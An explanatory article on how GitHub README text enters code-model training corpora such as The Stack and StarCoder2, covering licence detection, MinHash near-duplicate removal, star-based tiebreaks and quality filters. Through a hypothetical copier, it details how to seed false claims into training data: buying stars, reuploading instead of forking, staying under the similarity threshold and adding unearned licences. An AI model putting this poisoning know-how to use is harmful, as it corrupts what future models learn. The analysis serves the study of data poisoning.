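# GitHub repositories and star counts as a way into AI training data

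## How text in a GitHub repository reaches a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers collect a very large body of writing, called the corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, they train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Part of the corpus usually comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software. Anyone can open an account and publish there. Programmers also write a good deal of prose next to their code, including manuals, comments and introductions to their projects, and a model that trains on GitHub text learns from the prose too.

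Most developers do not publish their training corpora. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), most open model releases document their training with little more than a total token count. Public knowledge of how repository text reaches a model therefore comes mostly from the few projects that publish their methods.

### A small project on GitHub

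A GitHub repository is a folder that holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Suppose a programmer named Mara writes a small program called Harbourtide that calculates tide times, and puts it in a public repository. She adds a README, a text file that introduces the project. GitHub displays the README on the repository's front page, and it is often the first thing a visitor sees, according to GitHub's *About the repository README file*. Mara's README explains how to install the program and claims that "Harbourtide predicts high water within two minutes." She has never tested this claim, and GitHub does not require her to.

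Mara also has to decide on a licence, which states what other people may do with her files. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* explains that ordinary copyright applies without one. Other users may view and fork a public repository, but nobody may otherwise reproduce the work or build on it. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows reuse with few conditions. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, also allows reuse, but anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same terms. Mara chooses MIT and saves the licence text in a file named LICENSE. Some programmers mention their licence only in the README.

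Other users can now copy the project. If they use GitHub's copying function, the copy is called a fork, and the site displays the original's name beneath the fork's name, as GitHub's *About forks* shows. If they instead download Mara's files and upload them as a new repository, no such label appears.

Visitors can also star the repository. GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* describes a star as a bookmark and a sign of appreciation, and notes that many of the site's rankings depend on star counts. The list of users who have starred a repository is public. A user can star a repository with one click without having run the program, and some vendors sell stars.

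### From the repository to the corpus

Corpus builders first need a list of repositories. The open datasets get most of theirs from two public records, GH Archive, which logs public events on GitHub, and Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. By May 2026 Software Heritage held more than 400 million repositories from over 5,000 hosting platforms, according to *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026), and some of those repositories are no longer online anywhere else. Harbourtide may end up on such a list without any effort from Mara, or it may be left off. If she later deletes the repository, an archived copy may remain.

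The next step is to download the repositories. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) took only the most recently archived version of each repository's main branch, its official line of development. Such a snapshot contains the README only as it stood at that moment. It leaves out earlier wordings, and it includes a sentence that Mara added the previous evening just as it includes one that has been there for ten years.

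The licence check uses software that looks for licence texts and applies the result to neighbouring files, so a README generally passes or fails together with the code around it. Dataset builders disagree about projects with no licence, and successive versions of The Stack, the best-known open series of code datasets, have treated them differently.

Duplicate removal can discard Mara's README and keep somebody else's copy of it, as the worked example below shows. Quality filters, which usually run after duplicate removal but sometimes before it, can delete the file because of how its text looks. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped files with a phrase such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines and, for most languages, files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters were letters. Ordinary English prose easily passes rules like these. Some builders add a classifier, a small model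 that scores each file, and a README with little to teach may then score too low to be kept. None of these filters checks whether a file's claims are true, so a false claim in tidy prose passes as easily as a true one.

The remaining text is mixed with web pages, academic papers and other sources, and the mix determines how often the model trains on the README, if at all. The text is then divided for pretraining without regard to where one file ends and another begins. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for instance, joined documents end to end with a separator and cut the result into stretches of 4,096 tokens. When training reaches Mara's sentence, it adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "two" becomes slightly more probable after "Harbourtide predicts high water within".

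### Near-duplicates and Jaccard similarity

Programmers and people who run websites constantly copy files. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reports that one 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times in a web corpus. Models trained on data with duplicates removed reproduced memorised text ten times less often.

Exact copies are easy to find. Near-duplicates, files that share most but not all of their text, require a measure of overlap, and the usual one is Jaccard similarity. A program cuts each file into short overlapping fragments, then divides the number of distinct fragments that both files contain by the number found in either:

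J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose someone copies Mara's sentence and changes one word, so that it reads "Harbourtide predicts high water within five minutes". With fragments of two words, each version yields six:

| Fragments | Where they occur |
|---|---|
| Harbourtide predicts; predicts high; high water; water within | both versions |
| within two; two minutes | Mara's version only |
| within five; five minutes | the altered version only |

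The versions share four of eight fragments, so their similarity is 0.5. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no fragments in common score 0.

The same one-word change lowers the similarity much less in a whole file than in a single sentence. In a 300-word README where no fragment repeats, each version has 299 fragments. The two versions share 297, and 301 occur in at least one of them, so the similarity is about 0.99. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.95 with fragments of seven characters, and other builders set theirs lower. Under any of these rules, the two READMEs are near-duplicates, even though they make different claims about the same program.

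So it matters a great deal which copy the builder keeps, and practice varies. For web pages, *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps the most recently crawled copy. *K2-V2* (2025) prefers curated collections to general web crawls, and newer documents to older ones. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* gives priority to the copy from the repository with the most stars.

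The measure can miss repeated claims. "Expect tide times accurate to 120 seconds" makes much the same claim as Mara's sentence but shares no two-word fragment with it. The Beam report acknowledges that paraphrases and translations can score low, and that the fast search for candidate pairs misses some true matches. Comparing whole files also does little about a short sentence pasted into a thousand otherwise different READMEs. The Olmo 3 developers later removed repeated passages from within web pages, but only passages of at least 500 bytes, and Mara's claim is about 50 bytes long.

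### Mixture weights

A corpus builder rarely uses each source in proportion to its size. The mixture weight of a source is the share of all training tokens that comes from it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) sets out the quantities involved: the number of distinct tokens in a source, the total number of training tokens, and the fraction *h* of that total which the source receives. The average number of times the model trains on the source follows directly:

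repetitions = *h* × total training tokens / distinct tokens in the source

Olmo 3, for example, reports token counts for both the pool of available text and the final training mix. The pool held 9.31 trillion tokens, of which GitHub code made up 137 billion, or about 1.5%. In the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, GitHub code accounted for 409 billion, or 6.9%. The model therefore trained on that code about three times. Ordinary web pages, by contrast, fell from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the mix.

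The developers set these proportions by experiment rather than by judging the texts. They trained many very small models on different mixes, measured how each performed on test questions and programming tasks, and fitted a statistical model to predict which mix would do best. They also avoided repeating any source more than roughly four to seven times. They used the same procedure to balance the file types within the GitHub material, and it favoured the programming language Python over Markdown, the simple formatting notation in which most people write READMEs. Three repetitions is an average over all the code, so a README may well get fewer.

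Droste and colleagues used repository code three times in the first phase of training their model, Soofi S, and used machine-written material based on that code, such as question-and-answer pairs, twice. *OPEN-1B* weighted each source by its size on disk and stopped training after 0.89 of a pass through the data, so it used no document twice and left about one-ninth of the text unused.

If Mara's README is 500 tokens long and the model trains on it three times, it supplies 1,500 tokens, or about one in every four billion in a mix the size of Olmo 3's.

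### The same README as a web page

GitHub also serves each public README as a web page, so the text can also reach a model through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies the bulk of many corpora. Its pages go through different filters. The Olmo 3 developers began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. They removed spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The developers then scored the remaining pages with a classifier whose examples of good text came largely from collections of questions, answers and chatbot conversations. They repeated the pages with the best scores and dropped many of the worst.

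Licences and star counts play no part in that sequence. If Mara had chosen a licence that a code dataset excludes, her README could still get in as a web page. The README might also get in twice. *OPEN-1B* used its sources as they were and did no deduplication of its own, but a search for duplicates across all sources at once, as in *K2-V2*, could catch the second copy.

Mara's two-minute figure can also reach a model through other people's web pages, such as a blog post that quotes it. The largest single source of code in the first phase of Soofi S's training was a collection drawn from Common Crawl rather than from code-hosting sites. It consisted of tutorials, documentation, blog posts and question threads, with the prose around the code left in place.

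### Three separate questions

People who worry about GitHub as a way into training data often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether a repository's text enters a training corpus depends on that corpus's rules. Anyone can look up the rules for open datasets and often search the data itself, but for most commercial models, outsiders can only infer whether the text was included.

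Stars could affect what enters a training corpus in two ways. A builder might admit only repositories above some number of stars, in which case extra stars could lift Harbourtide above the threshold. Or a builder might use stars to choose among near-duplicates. A copy of Harbourtide with an altered README and more stars could then displace Mara's original, and the corpus would contain the altered claim instead of hers. If a builder ignores stars, buying them has no effect at this stage, though it may still improve a project's standing with human visitors.

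One sentence among the trillions of tokens in a training corpus may have no detectable effect on the model, or it may matter a good deal if hardly anything else in the corpus concerns Harbourtide. Researchers use the term data poisoning for changing training data in order to change how the resulting model behaves. The usual examples are attacks, such as teaching a model to suggest insecure code. A seeded claim, which is similar but milder, is a statement that someone publishes so that future models will learn it from their training data. Mara's sentence would be a seeded claim if she had written it with models in mind rather than sailors, even if the wording were the same. To find out whether the sentence affected a model, a researcher would ideally train two models on corpora that differ only in that sentence, and then ask both how accurate Harbourtide is.

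## The Stack: which repositories get in and which copy is kept

The builders of The Stack publish most of their rules for choosing files. BigCode, an open collaboration led by ServiceNow, a software company, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, produced the first two versions. Hugging Face's own code research team produced the third. BigCode trained its StarCoder models on the earlier versions, and Nvidia and JetBrains also used them, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. A rule about which README to keep can therefore affect several companies' models.

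### How the dataset grew

The first version of *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) contained 3.1 terabytes of code in 30 programming languages. BigCode later expanded it to 6.4 terabytes. The sizes below come from Hugging Face.

| | Version 1 (2022) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | about 550 billion tokens | about 4.9 trillion tokens |
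| Languages | 358 | 618 | 713 |
| Newest code | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Files with no licence found | left out | kept | kept |
| Near-duplicate threshold | 0.85, later 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Which near-duplicate stays | no star rule described | most stars and forks, then latest commit | most stars, then most forks, then permissive licence, then oldest repository |

The training set grew much faster than the raw collection. Lozhkov and colleagues counted 775 billion tokens in their largest selection of version 2 code, more than the figure in the table. Even by their count, version 3 has six times as much training text, from a raw collection less than twice the size. Some of the difference comes from a bug in version 2's duplicate removal, which deleted more files than intended. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the team discovered the bug while building version 3.

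### Getting onto the list

For version 1 of The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues collected every repository name that appeared in GH Archive between January 2015 and March 2022, about 221 million in all. A single fork or issue comment was enough for a repository to appear there. They managed to download 137 million of the repositories. Some of the others had since disappeared or become private.

Version 3 covers the repositories named in GH Archive and every GitHub repository that Software Heritage had on record on 18 May 2025. Hugging Face sent a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, to each one. The crawler recorded the repository's star count, fork count and creation date, and downloaded one snapshot of its default (main) branch. It finished on 7 August 2025 with snapshots of 224 million repositories. It skipped binary files, such as images, and files larger than 5 megabytes,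 but a README is unlikely to be either.

The star count is also a snapshot from the crawler's visit, so later stars do not count. If a project bought 200 stars in the spring of 2025 and GitHub removed them that autumn, the dataset still records them.

The crawler downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars, but set no minimum for other repositories. Some other dataset builders set a star threshold for every repository. The first three repositories in the public preview of version 3 have no stars, and one of them contains a single file, written to practise making navigation bars.

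The fork rule probably keeps out many idle copies, but it is easy to avoid. Suppose Felix forks Harbourtide and rewrites its README. His fork needs five stars to get in, which he could get from five friends. He wouldn't need any stars if he uploaded Harbourtide's files as a new repository that isn't labelled as a fork.

### What the licence check decides

Hugging Face detects licences with a program called ScanCode. It scans only files whose names suggest they contain licence information, such as LICENSE, COPYING, NOTICE or MIT.txt. It also scans READMEs, so a licence mentioned only there can still count.

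ScanCode's findings then spread to the files nearby. A licence file in Harbourtide's top folder covers the whole project. A licence file in a subfolder covers only that subfolder and whatever lies below it, and files there carry both licences. The outcome for each file depends on the combination:

| What ScanCode finds for a file | Label | Result in version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one permissive licence and no conflicting one | permissive | kept |
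| No licence, or only legal text that is not a licence | no licence | kept |
| A non-permissive licence, such as the GPL | non-permissive | left out |

Suppose Mara copies a GPL-licensed library, with its own licence file, into a subfolder of her repository. The Stack excludes the library's files but keeps her README in the top folder.

Version 1 had a much narrower rule and kept only permissively licensed files. Kocetkov and colleagues found no licence for 82% of the repositories they downloaded. The rule kept 29 million of about 136 million files in Markdown, the format of most READMEs. It also lowered performance. The team trained small models on Python code and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With 100 attempts per problem, a model trained on permissively licensed code solved 37% of them, and a model trained on code under any licence or none solved 44%. The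 team had already removed near-duplicates from both training sets.

Lozhkov and colleagues admitted unlicensed files in version 2, and version 3 does the same. They continued to exclude copyleft code, partly because they were unsure how its programmers felt about model training and partly because there was relatively little of it. The dataset therefore leaves out GPL projects but includes unlicensed ones, even though the GPL grants the public more rights than having no licence does. Version 3 labels each file as permissive or unlicensed, so developers can remove the unlicensed ones before training.

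The licence check sorts files by the licence their owners declare, whether or not their contents are true. The MIT licence allows modification, so Felix may keep Mara's licence and replace her claim about accuracy with a wilder one. ScanCode will give his README the same label as hers. If ScanCode finds no licence in his repository, the README still passes.

### How the builders find near-duplicates

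Duplicate removal affects a large part of any code dataset. Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded repositories containing 51.8 billion files, of which only 5.3 billion were distinct. Of the distinct files with permissive licences, 39% were near-duplicates of others. When these were removed from the training data, a small model solved 37% of HumanEval problems within 100 attempts, up from 27%. The builders therefore have a strong reason to remove near-duplicates, whether or not they care which copy remains.

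Billions of files are too many to compare pair by pair, so BigCode uses a shortcut called MinHash, which *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (2023) explains. A program converts every five-word fragment of a file into a number with a hash function, a formula whose results look random but are always the same for the same input. It then keeps the smallest number for each file. Two files have the same smallest number if the fragment that produced it occurs in both, and the probability of this equals their Jaccard similarity.

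One such comparison reveals little, so the program repeats the procedure 256 times, scrambling the numbers differently each time. The 256 results form the file's signature. If two signatures agree in 244 places, the estimated similarity is 244/256, or about 0.95. For a pair whose true similarity is 0.7, the estimate typically falls between 0.67 and 0.73, so a pair close to the threshold may land on either side of it.

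To avoid comparing every signature with every other, the program divides each one into bands and looks only for files that match in at least one whole band. With *b* bands of *r* numbers each, a pair with similarity *s* becomes a candidate with this probability:

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 32 bands of eight numbers, for instance, a pair with similarity 0.95 is almost certain to become a candidate. At 0.7 the probability is about 85%, and at 0.3 it is about 0.2%. A search like this almost never misses a copy of a long README with small edits, but it sometimes misses one that has been rewritten more heavily.

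The program then joins the matching pairs into clusters. If file A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C have much less in common. BigCode at first checked the real overlap between files in a cluster, but later stopped because its experiments showed that models did best when it treated every candidate as a duplicate. Version 3 brings a check back. Hugging Face's step-by-step description puts this check before the clustering, which would still allow chains like A, B and C, but its summary table puts it afterwards.

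BigCode also lengthened the fragments it compares from one word to five. An early version of The Stack used single words, and many of the matches were false. Comparing single words ignores their order, so "Harbourtide is more accurate than Tidewell" and "Tidewell is more accurate than Harbourtide" would have a similarity of 1, whereas comparing five-word fragments distinguishes them.

Version 2 searched for duplicates only within each programming language. Version 3 searches across all languages, so it can match a README in Markdown with a copy saved as plain text.

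### Which copy survives

For the training set, Hugging Face keeps the file in each cluster whose repository has the most stars. It breaks ties by most forks, then a permissive licence, then the oldest repository, and doesn't consider the file's text at any step.

Version 2 also ranked files first by stars and forks, but broke ties in favour of the latest commit (the most recent saved change). Lozhkov and colleagues explain that they did this to preserve repository context, because they wanted to show the model whole projects with a program's files side by side. If they had picked at random from each cluster, one of Harbourtide's files might have come from Mara's repository and the next from a stranger's copy. Ranking by stars usually keeps a project's files together, but it was not meant to test their accuracy and does not do so.

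#### A worked example

Suppose Mara's README is now 1,000 words long. It contains at most 996 five-word fragments, since the last one begins at word 996. Felix uploads the project as a new repository and replaces 20 consecutive words in the middle of the README, changing Harbourtide's claimed accuracy from within two minutes to within ten seconds.

A changed word affects every fragment that contains it. The first affected fragment begins four words before Felix's passage and the last begins at the passage's final word, which makes 24 altogether. Mara's README has 24 fragments that his lacks, and his has 24 that hers lacks. If no fragment repeats, the similarity is:

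J = (996 − 24) / (996 + 24) = 972 / 1,020 ≈ 0.95

This is far above 0.7, so only one of the two READMEs can enter the training set. The table applies if both projects have an MIT licence and no forks, Mara's repository is older, Felix made the latest commit, and no third copy has more stars than either.

| Mara's stars | Felix's stars | Version 3 keeps | Version 2 keeps | With creation date first |
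|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | Mara's README | Mara's README | Mara's README |
| 40 | 300 | Felix's README | Felix's README | Mara's README |
| 0 | 1 | Felix's README | Felix's README | Mara's README |
| 0 | 0 | Mara's README | Felix's README | Mara's README |

The last two rows probably matter most, because only the tiebreaks protect a project that nobody has starred. In version 2, Felix could have his copy kept instead of Mara's by changing something after she did. Version 3 prevents this, but a single star on Felix's copy is enough to get it kept instead. A well-known project with 50,000 stars is much harder to displace.

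The licence tiebreak can also keep the wrong copy. Suppose neither project has any stars or forks, and Mara never added a licence. If Felix adds an MIT licence to his copy, which he has no right to do, his README is kept, because the licence tiebreak comes before the date tiebreak.

Felix's copies of Mara's other files are likely to be kept too, because the same selection applies to each file, and his copy is kept if his repository has more stars than hers. The training set would then contain Mara's code in Felix's repository, next to Felix's description of it. Version 3 groups files by repository, so a model may well train on the two together.

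Most of these contests arise without anyone like Felix, because programmers copy libraries into their own projects, students upload the same exercises, and many READMEs come from templates.

#### How much Felix can change

Felix replaces Mara's claim only if the two files remain near-duplicates. In a 1,000-word README, he can rewrite up to 171 consecutive words, about a sixth of the file, before the similarity drops below 0.7. Scattered edits lower the similarity faster because each one also changes the fragments that overlap its edges. Rewriting seven separate 20-word passages leaves the similarity at about 0.71, and rewriting an eighth lowers it to about 0.68.

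If the similarity between the files is below the threshold, both can enter the training set, which would then contain two conflicting descriptions of Harbourtide.

In a short README, a small edit is enough for both versions to survive. A 100-word file has 96 fragments. Replacing 20 words in the middle leaves 72 shared fragments out of 120, a similarity of 0.6, so both versions are kept. The same edit has the same result in any README under 140 words, apart from noise in the estimate. Stars therefore matter when a long README has a small change, but hardly at all when the README is short or thoroughly rewritten.

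#### Ranking by creation date first

If Hugging Face put creation date at the top of its list, Mara's README would be kept in every row of the table, however many stars Felix bought, because her repository is older. Stars would then matter only for forks, which would still need five to get in.

The change would cause other problems. Developers sometimes abandon a repository and continue the project in a new one. The rule would then favor the old repository, and an outdated README could displace the current one. The rule also uses the age of the repository, which may be much older than the text. If Felix owned a repository from 2012, he could put his altered copy of Harbourtide there, and the rule would keep it instead of Mara's. The dataset records a date for each file, but Hugging Face warns that these dates are only as accurate as GitHub's metadata.

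I think the stronger argument for stars is that they usually point to the copy people actually use.

Developers can make a different choice from Hugging Face's, because the company also publishes the full collection with all the near-duplicates. Each file there has a cluster number, and each repository has its star count and creation date. A researcher could use the cluster numbers and dates to rank the copies in each cluster by age and count how many of the selected READMEs would change. A developer could also set a star threshold, which Hugging Face did not do.

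### Quality filters and personal data

In version 3, the quality filters and limits on bulky formats remove more data by volume than duplicate removal does. Hugging Face lists 113.7 terabytes for the full collection, 99.3 after duplicate removal and 15.9 in the training set.

The filters are largely those of version 2, and READMEs pass them easily. One filter removes files with very long lines, which often contain data instead of code, but it exempts Markdown, where a whole paragraph may be a single line. Hugging Face caps the total amount of XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript, but lists no cap for Markdown. A README could still be left out if it contains a large image embedded as encoded text, or if its repository is over 1.5 gigabytes, because Hugging Face keeps only a random part of repositories that large.

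Lozhkov and colleagues also ran an antivirus program over version 2 and removed 59,442 of 654 million files. The program looked for known malicious software, so it would not have flagged a false sentence in a README.

The last change to the text is to replace personal data with placeholders. Hugging Face uses a model called StarPII to search each file for names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and IP addresses. This could weaken some seeded claims. If Felix's README says that a named harbour master endorses the program, the training set may keep the endorsement without the name. StarPII is not supposed to remove "Harbourtide", because it is the name of a program. The detection is imperfect, and the full collection does not go through this step.

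### Opting out

People can check whether their code is in The Stack with a search tool called "Am I in The Stack?" and can ask for its removal. For version 1, Kocetkov and colleagues asked owners to fill in a form and confirm their identity through their GitHub account. BigCode would then remove all public repositories under that username from the next release. It also required anyone who downloaded the dataset to use the most recent version, so that removals would take effect.

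By the November 2023 deadline, only 91 users and organisations had opted out of version 2, according to Lozhkov and colleagues. The team removed those accounts' 1,561 repositories, which took 22,066 files out of a dataset of several hundred million.

For version 3, Hugging Face removes repositories on request before each patch release. A request that arrives after publication does not affect copies that people have already downloaded, and those copies contain the text of the files. Version 2 contained only identifiers, which users had to use to download the files from Software Heritage.

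The owner of a repository also decides whether to opt out, and may not have written much of the code. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion on the NixOS operating system's forum, one contributor objected to the project's inclusion but had no authority to withdraw it. Others replied that the MIT licence already permits such use. One participant offered to put the question on the agenda of the project's steering committee, and welcomed the training because it would make models better at Nix, the project's language.

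Mara can withdraw Harbourtide, but not Felix's copy, which belongs to a different account. Lozhkov and colleagues describe removing duplicates first and then opted-out repositories. In that order, if Mara's README had been the copy kept from its cluster, her request would leave the dataset with neither version. If the builders later repeated the deduplication without her repository, they would keep Felix's README instead.

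## StarCoder2: README files, manuals and discussions as training text

Lozhkov and colleagues built version 2 of The Stack to train StarCoder2, a family of three code models released in 2024. Their paper also documents each source of prose in the training corpus. The code dataset contains 81 million Markdown files, and the team added discussions, manuals, notebooks and books from elsewhere.

Markdown takes up 244 gigabytes of the largest model's code data, more than any programming language. C++ is next with 211. Markdown ranks first partly because the team cut Java from 480 gigabytes to 200 and JavaScript from 277 to 200, to bring the big languages closer in size. The team also cut HTML to about 100 gigabytes but kept nearly all the Markdown, because it expected Markdown to contain more documentation about code.

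The table shows the main sources of prose in the training corpus of the largest StarCoder2 model. The model has 15 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the corpus contains 913 billion tokens.

| Source | Where the team found it | Tokens (billions) | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown files | Software Heritage | about 80 | 9% |
| Notebooks | Software Heritage and Kaggle | 32.7 | 3.6% |
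| Pull requests | GH Archive and Software Heritage | 19.5 | 2.1% |
| Issues | GH Archive | 11.1 | 1.2% |
| Stack Overflow questions | the site's data dump | 10.3 | 1.1% |
| Manuals and books | package sites, documentation websites, a list of free books | 1.6 | 0.2% |

The Markdown figure comes from *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small general-purpose model trained partly on the same data. English Wikipedia supplied 6.1 billion tokens to the corpus, so Markdown supplied about 13 times as much. These figures only roughly indicate the amount of prose, because notebooks and pull requests contain a lot of code, many Markdown files include code examples, and the table leaves out comments inside programs. The Markdown files include course notes, change logs and whole blogs as well as READMEs.

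The largest model trained on 4.1 trillion tokens, which is about four and a half passes through the corpus. The two smaller models trained on only 17 programming languages but kept Markdown and several other documentation formats. If the amount of Markdown stayed the same, it made up about 13% of the smallest model's corpus.

### Discussions, notebooks and answers

Plain-text files had to meet a stricter rule than Markdown files. The team kept a text file only if its name contained "requirement" or was one of a few standard names, such as README, NOTES or TODO. Mara's README could therefore be included if she wrote it in plain text, but a manual called guide.txt could not.

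An issue is a discussion thread attached to a repository, where users report faults or ask questions. Lozhkov and colleagues removed comments by bots, dropped issues with fewer than 200 characters of text and shortened very long comments. They used the number of participants as a sign of quality and kept threads with at least two users. They also kept single-user threads if the comments totalled fewer than 7,000 characters. Most threads are under that limit.

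Suppose a user asks on Mara's repository how accurate Harbourtide is, and Felix replies at some length that it is accurate to within ten seconds. The thread has two participants and passes the filter. It would also pass if Felix had written the question from a second account. The team replaced usernames with numbers, which protects privacy but removes any sign that Felix, rather than Mara, made the claim.

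The team filtered pull requests more strictly, keeping 3.3 million of about 300 million. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a repository, together with the discussion about it. Each one had to be approved or merged, and the team removed any that were opened by bots or had descriptions under 20 characters. Approval means somebody on the project accepted the change, but Felix can approve any change he likes in his own copy of Harbourtide.

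The team also sampled pull requests so that large projects would not dominate. It kept a repository's only pull request with a probability of 80%, and lowered the probability to 10% for repositories with 1,000 pull requests. Repositories with more than 1,000 contributed about 100 each. This sampling favours small projects, unlike ranking near-duplicates by stars, which favours popular ones.

Notebooks are documents that alternate explanatory text with code and its results. For one of its two notebook formats, the team paired each block of Python code with the text just before it, so that the text serves as a natural instruction for the code. The team also collected 3.6 million notebooks from Kaggle, a data science platform, and kept 580,000 after cleaning and removing near-duplicates. If a Kaggle notebook used a published dataset, the team added the dataset's title and description at the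 top.

From Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, Lozhkov and colleagues kept questions with at least three answers. They trained a classifier to distinguish good question-and-answer pairs from pairs in which the answer belonged to a different question. Such a classifier is good at catching off-topic answers but has trouble telling wrong answers from correct ones when both address the question.

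The Stack Overflow text includes each answer's votes and can show which answer was selected. Repository files come with less context, since the training text gives the repository's name and each file's path only half the time. Star counts helped determine which near-duplicate was kept, but the training text does not include them with the README.

### Popular packages and an open list of books

Popularity most directly influenced the smallest source, the manuals. Programmers usually install other people's libraries through a package manager, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Lozhkov and colleagues took the names of the most popular libraries from libraries.io, a site that indexes packages, then looked up each library's homepage and crawled the documentation they found there. If a library had no dedicated documentation, they used the README from the package manager's site, according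 to the dataset's description on Hugging Face. The finished set, including books and other manuals, has 59,733 documents.

The StarCoder2 paper does not explain how the team measured popularity. Libraries.io has its own ranking for search results, called SourceRank, and the site's documentation page, *Overview*, gives the formula. A package scores single points for such things as a README, a valid licence and a recent release. Stars and dependent projects (other packages that use this one) count as follows:

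points from stars = log(stars) / 2

points from dependent projects = 2 × log(dependent projects)

Going from 40 stars to 4,000 would earn Harbourtide as many points as going from 5 dependent projects to 16. Buying stars would therefore be a weak way to get a manual into the corpus under this ranking. Felix might do better by publishing a dozen small packages that all depend on his. Whether either trick would have been enough depends on the team's cutoff for popular libraries.

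The team collected other manuals by crawling 23 hand-picked documentation websites, including those of the Linux kernel, Nvidia and the MATLAB programming environment. It also searched existing web crawls for pages with programming constructs in the text or "docs." in the address. Mara can't add Harbourtide to the 23 sites, but she can put her manual at an address that begins with "docs.".

The books came from a list called Free Programming Books, which is itself a GitHub repository. The team collected links to PDF files and extracted the text of 3,541 books. Anyone can propose an addition to the list. The contribution rules in EbookFoundation's *Freely available programming books* mostly concern formatting, working links and free access. Contributors first look at a work's own description to decide whether it is a book. The project welcomes people making their first pull request, and an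 automated check looks for errors such as links in the wrong order.

A maintainer still has to accept each addition, so the list has some human review. But it contains only links, and whoever runs a linked website can later replace the PDF without changing the list. A corpus builder who downloads the file after that gets the new version.

Lozhkov and colleagues later scanned repositories, issues and pull requests for malicious software and honoured removal requests, but did neither for documentation. If Harbourtide had been a popular package and Mara had opted out, the team would have removed her repository but could still have kept her manual.

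### What the filters check

Most code filters look for files that no person wrote, such as stored data or the output of another program. For most languages, StarCoder2's filters delete a file if its lines average more than 100 characters or if any line exceeds 1,000. Markdown is exempt from these limits, as it was in version 3 of The Stack. The filters delete a Markdown file for line length only if a line exceeds 100,000 characters.

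After duplicate removal, the collection had 82.8 million Markdown files. The remaining steps removed fewer than 2% of them, leaving 81.4 million in the final training set. The same steps reduced the number of HTML files from 90 million to 5 million.

Other developers have written separate rules for prose. The CodeFuse and Ling teams at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, did so for their code model Ling-Coder-Lite, described in *Every Sample Matters* (2025). They could not reuse the limits on line length either. Some of their rules for Markdown, web pages, notebooks and discussions remove texts with image references, links or placeholders. If applied strictly, such rules would delete many READMEs, including Mara's if she linked to a tide table.

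The Ant Group teams also scored Markdown files with a small model, because many files had nothing to do with code and some were toxic. They kept only the files that scored high for relevance to code and educational value, about 11 billion tokens. To test each new dataset, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on the new data mixed with the old, and another on the old data alone. They accepted the new data only if it improved scores on programming tasks. Those scores would hardly change if the data contained false claims about other subjects, such as tides.

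*SmolLM2* describes a similar selection by educational value, used to produce the Stack-Edu dataset. The developers asked a large language model to rate samples of StarCoder2's data from 0 to 5, then trained a classifier for each language on the ratings. Under the published instructions, which were written for Python, samples earn points for practical concepts, clear structure, helpful comments and step-by-step explanations. For programming languages, the developers could choose a cut-off by testing how well models trained on the filtered files wrote code. Their benchmark did not cover Markdown, so they chose a cut-off of 3 after examining the results.

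This filter was much stricter with Markdown than StarCoder2's had been. It cut Markdown from 80.4 billion tokens to 14.0 billion, a larger percentage cut than for any of the 14 programming languages. *CodeGraph* (2026), which uses Stack-Edu to build a database of what programs do, counts about 22 million Markdown files among the 167 million that remained. A badly written README would probably fail the filter, but a clear, step-by-step tutorial would do well even if it contained a false claim. Anyone who wants a claim to pass this kind of filter therefore has a reason to write good documentation around it.

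In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected GitHub repositories independently of The Stack. They say their first round of content checks tests whether text is usable, not whether it is correct. Later rules remove Markdown files with fewer than 30 characters, files made up mostly of numbers, and files with phrases such as "do not edit" near the top. For several other documentation formats, the only additional filter checks for garbled text.

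The closest thing to a factual check in these papers applies to comments inside programs. For Ling-Coder-Lite, the Ant Group teams collected pairs of code and comments, partly from repositories with at least ten stars. They had a large model check 25,600 pairs line by line for whether each comment matched its code, then used the results to train a much smaller model, which checked the rest. It could catch a comment that says a function sorts numbers in ascending order when the code sorts them in descending order. The teams did not apply the check to READMEs, and it could not settle Mara's claim anyway. That would require comparing Harbourtide's predictions with measured tides, and none of the rules in these papers compares a claim with evidence from outside the repository.

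### What version 3 of The Stack keeps

According to Hugging Face's description of the dataset, version 3 contains source code and notebooks but leaves out the issues, pull requests, package manuals, books and Stack Overflow answers that went into StarCoder2. Felix's reply on Mara's issue page would therefore no longer be included, but his README still could be, because Markdown files inside repositories count as source files. Version 3 also keeps the explanatory text in notebooks but removes their results and embedded images.

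The description does not give Markdown's share and refers readers to separate statistics for each language. If Markdown still made up about a tenth of the code data, as it did for StarCoder2, version 3's training set would contain nearly 500 billion tokens of it. The true figure could be quite different, since Hugging Face crawled GitHub again. Tu and colleagues found that Markdown made up 3.4% of the files in their collection, but they counted files before removing near-duplicates, and a file count is a poor measure of the amount of text.

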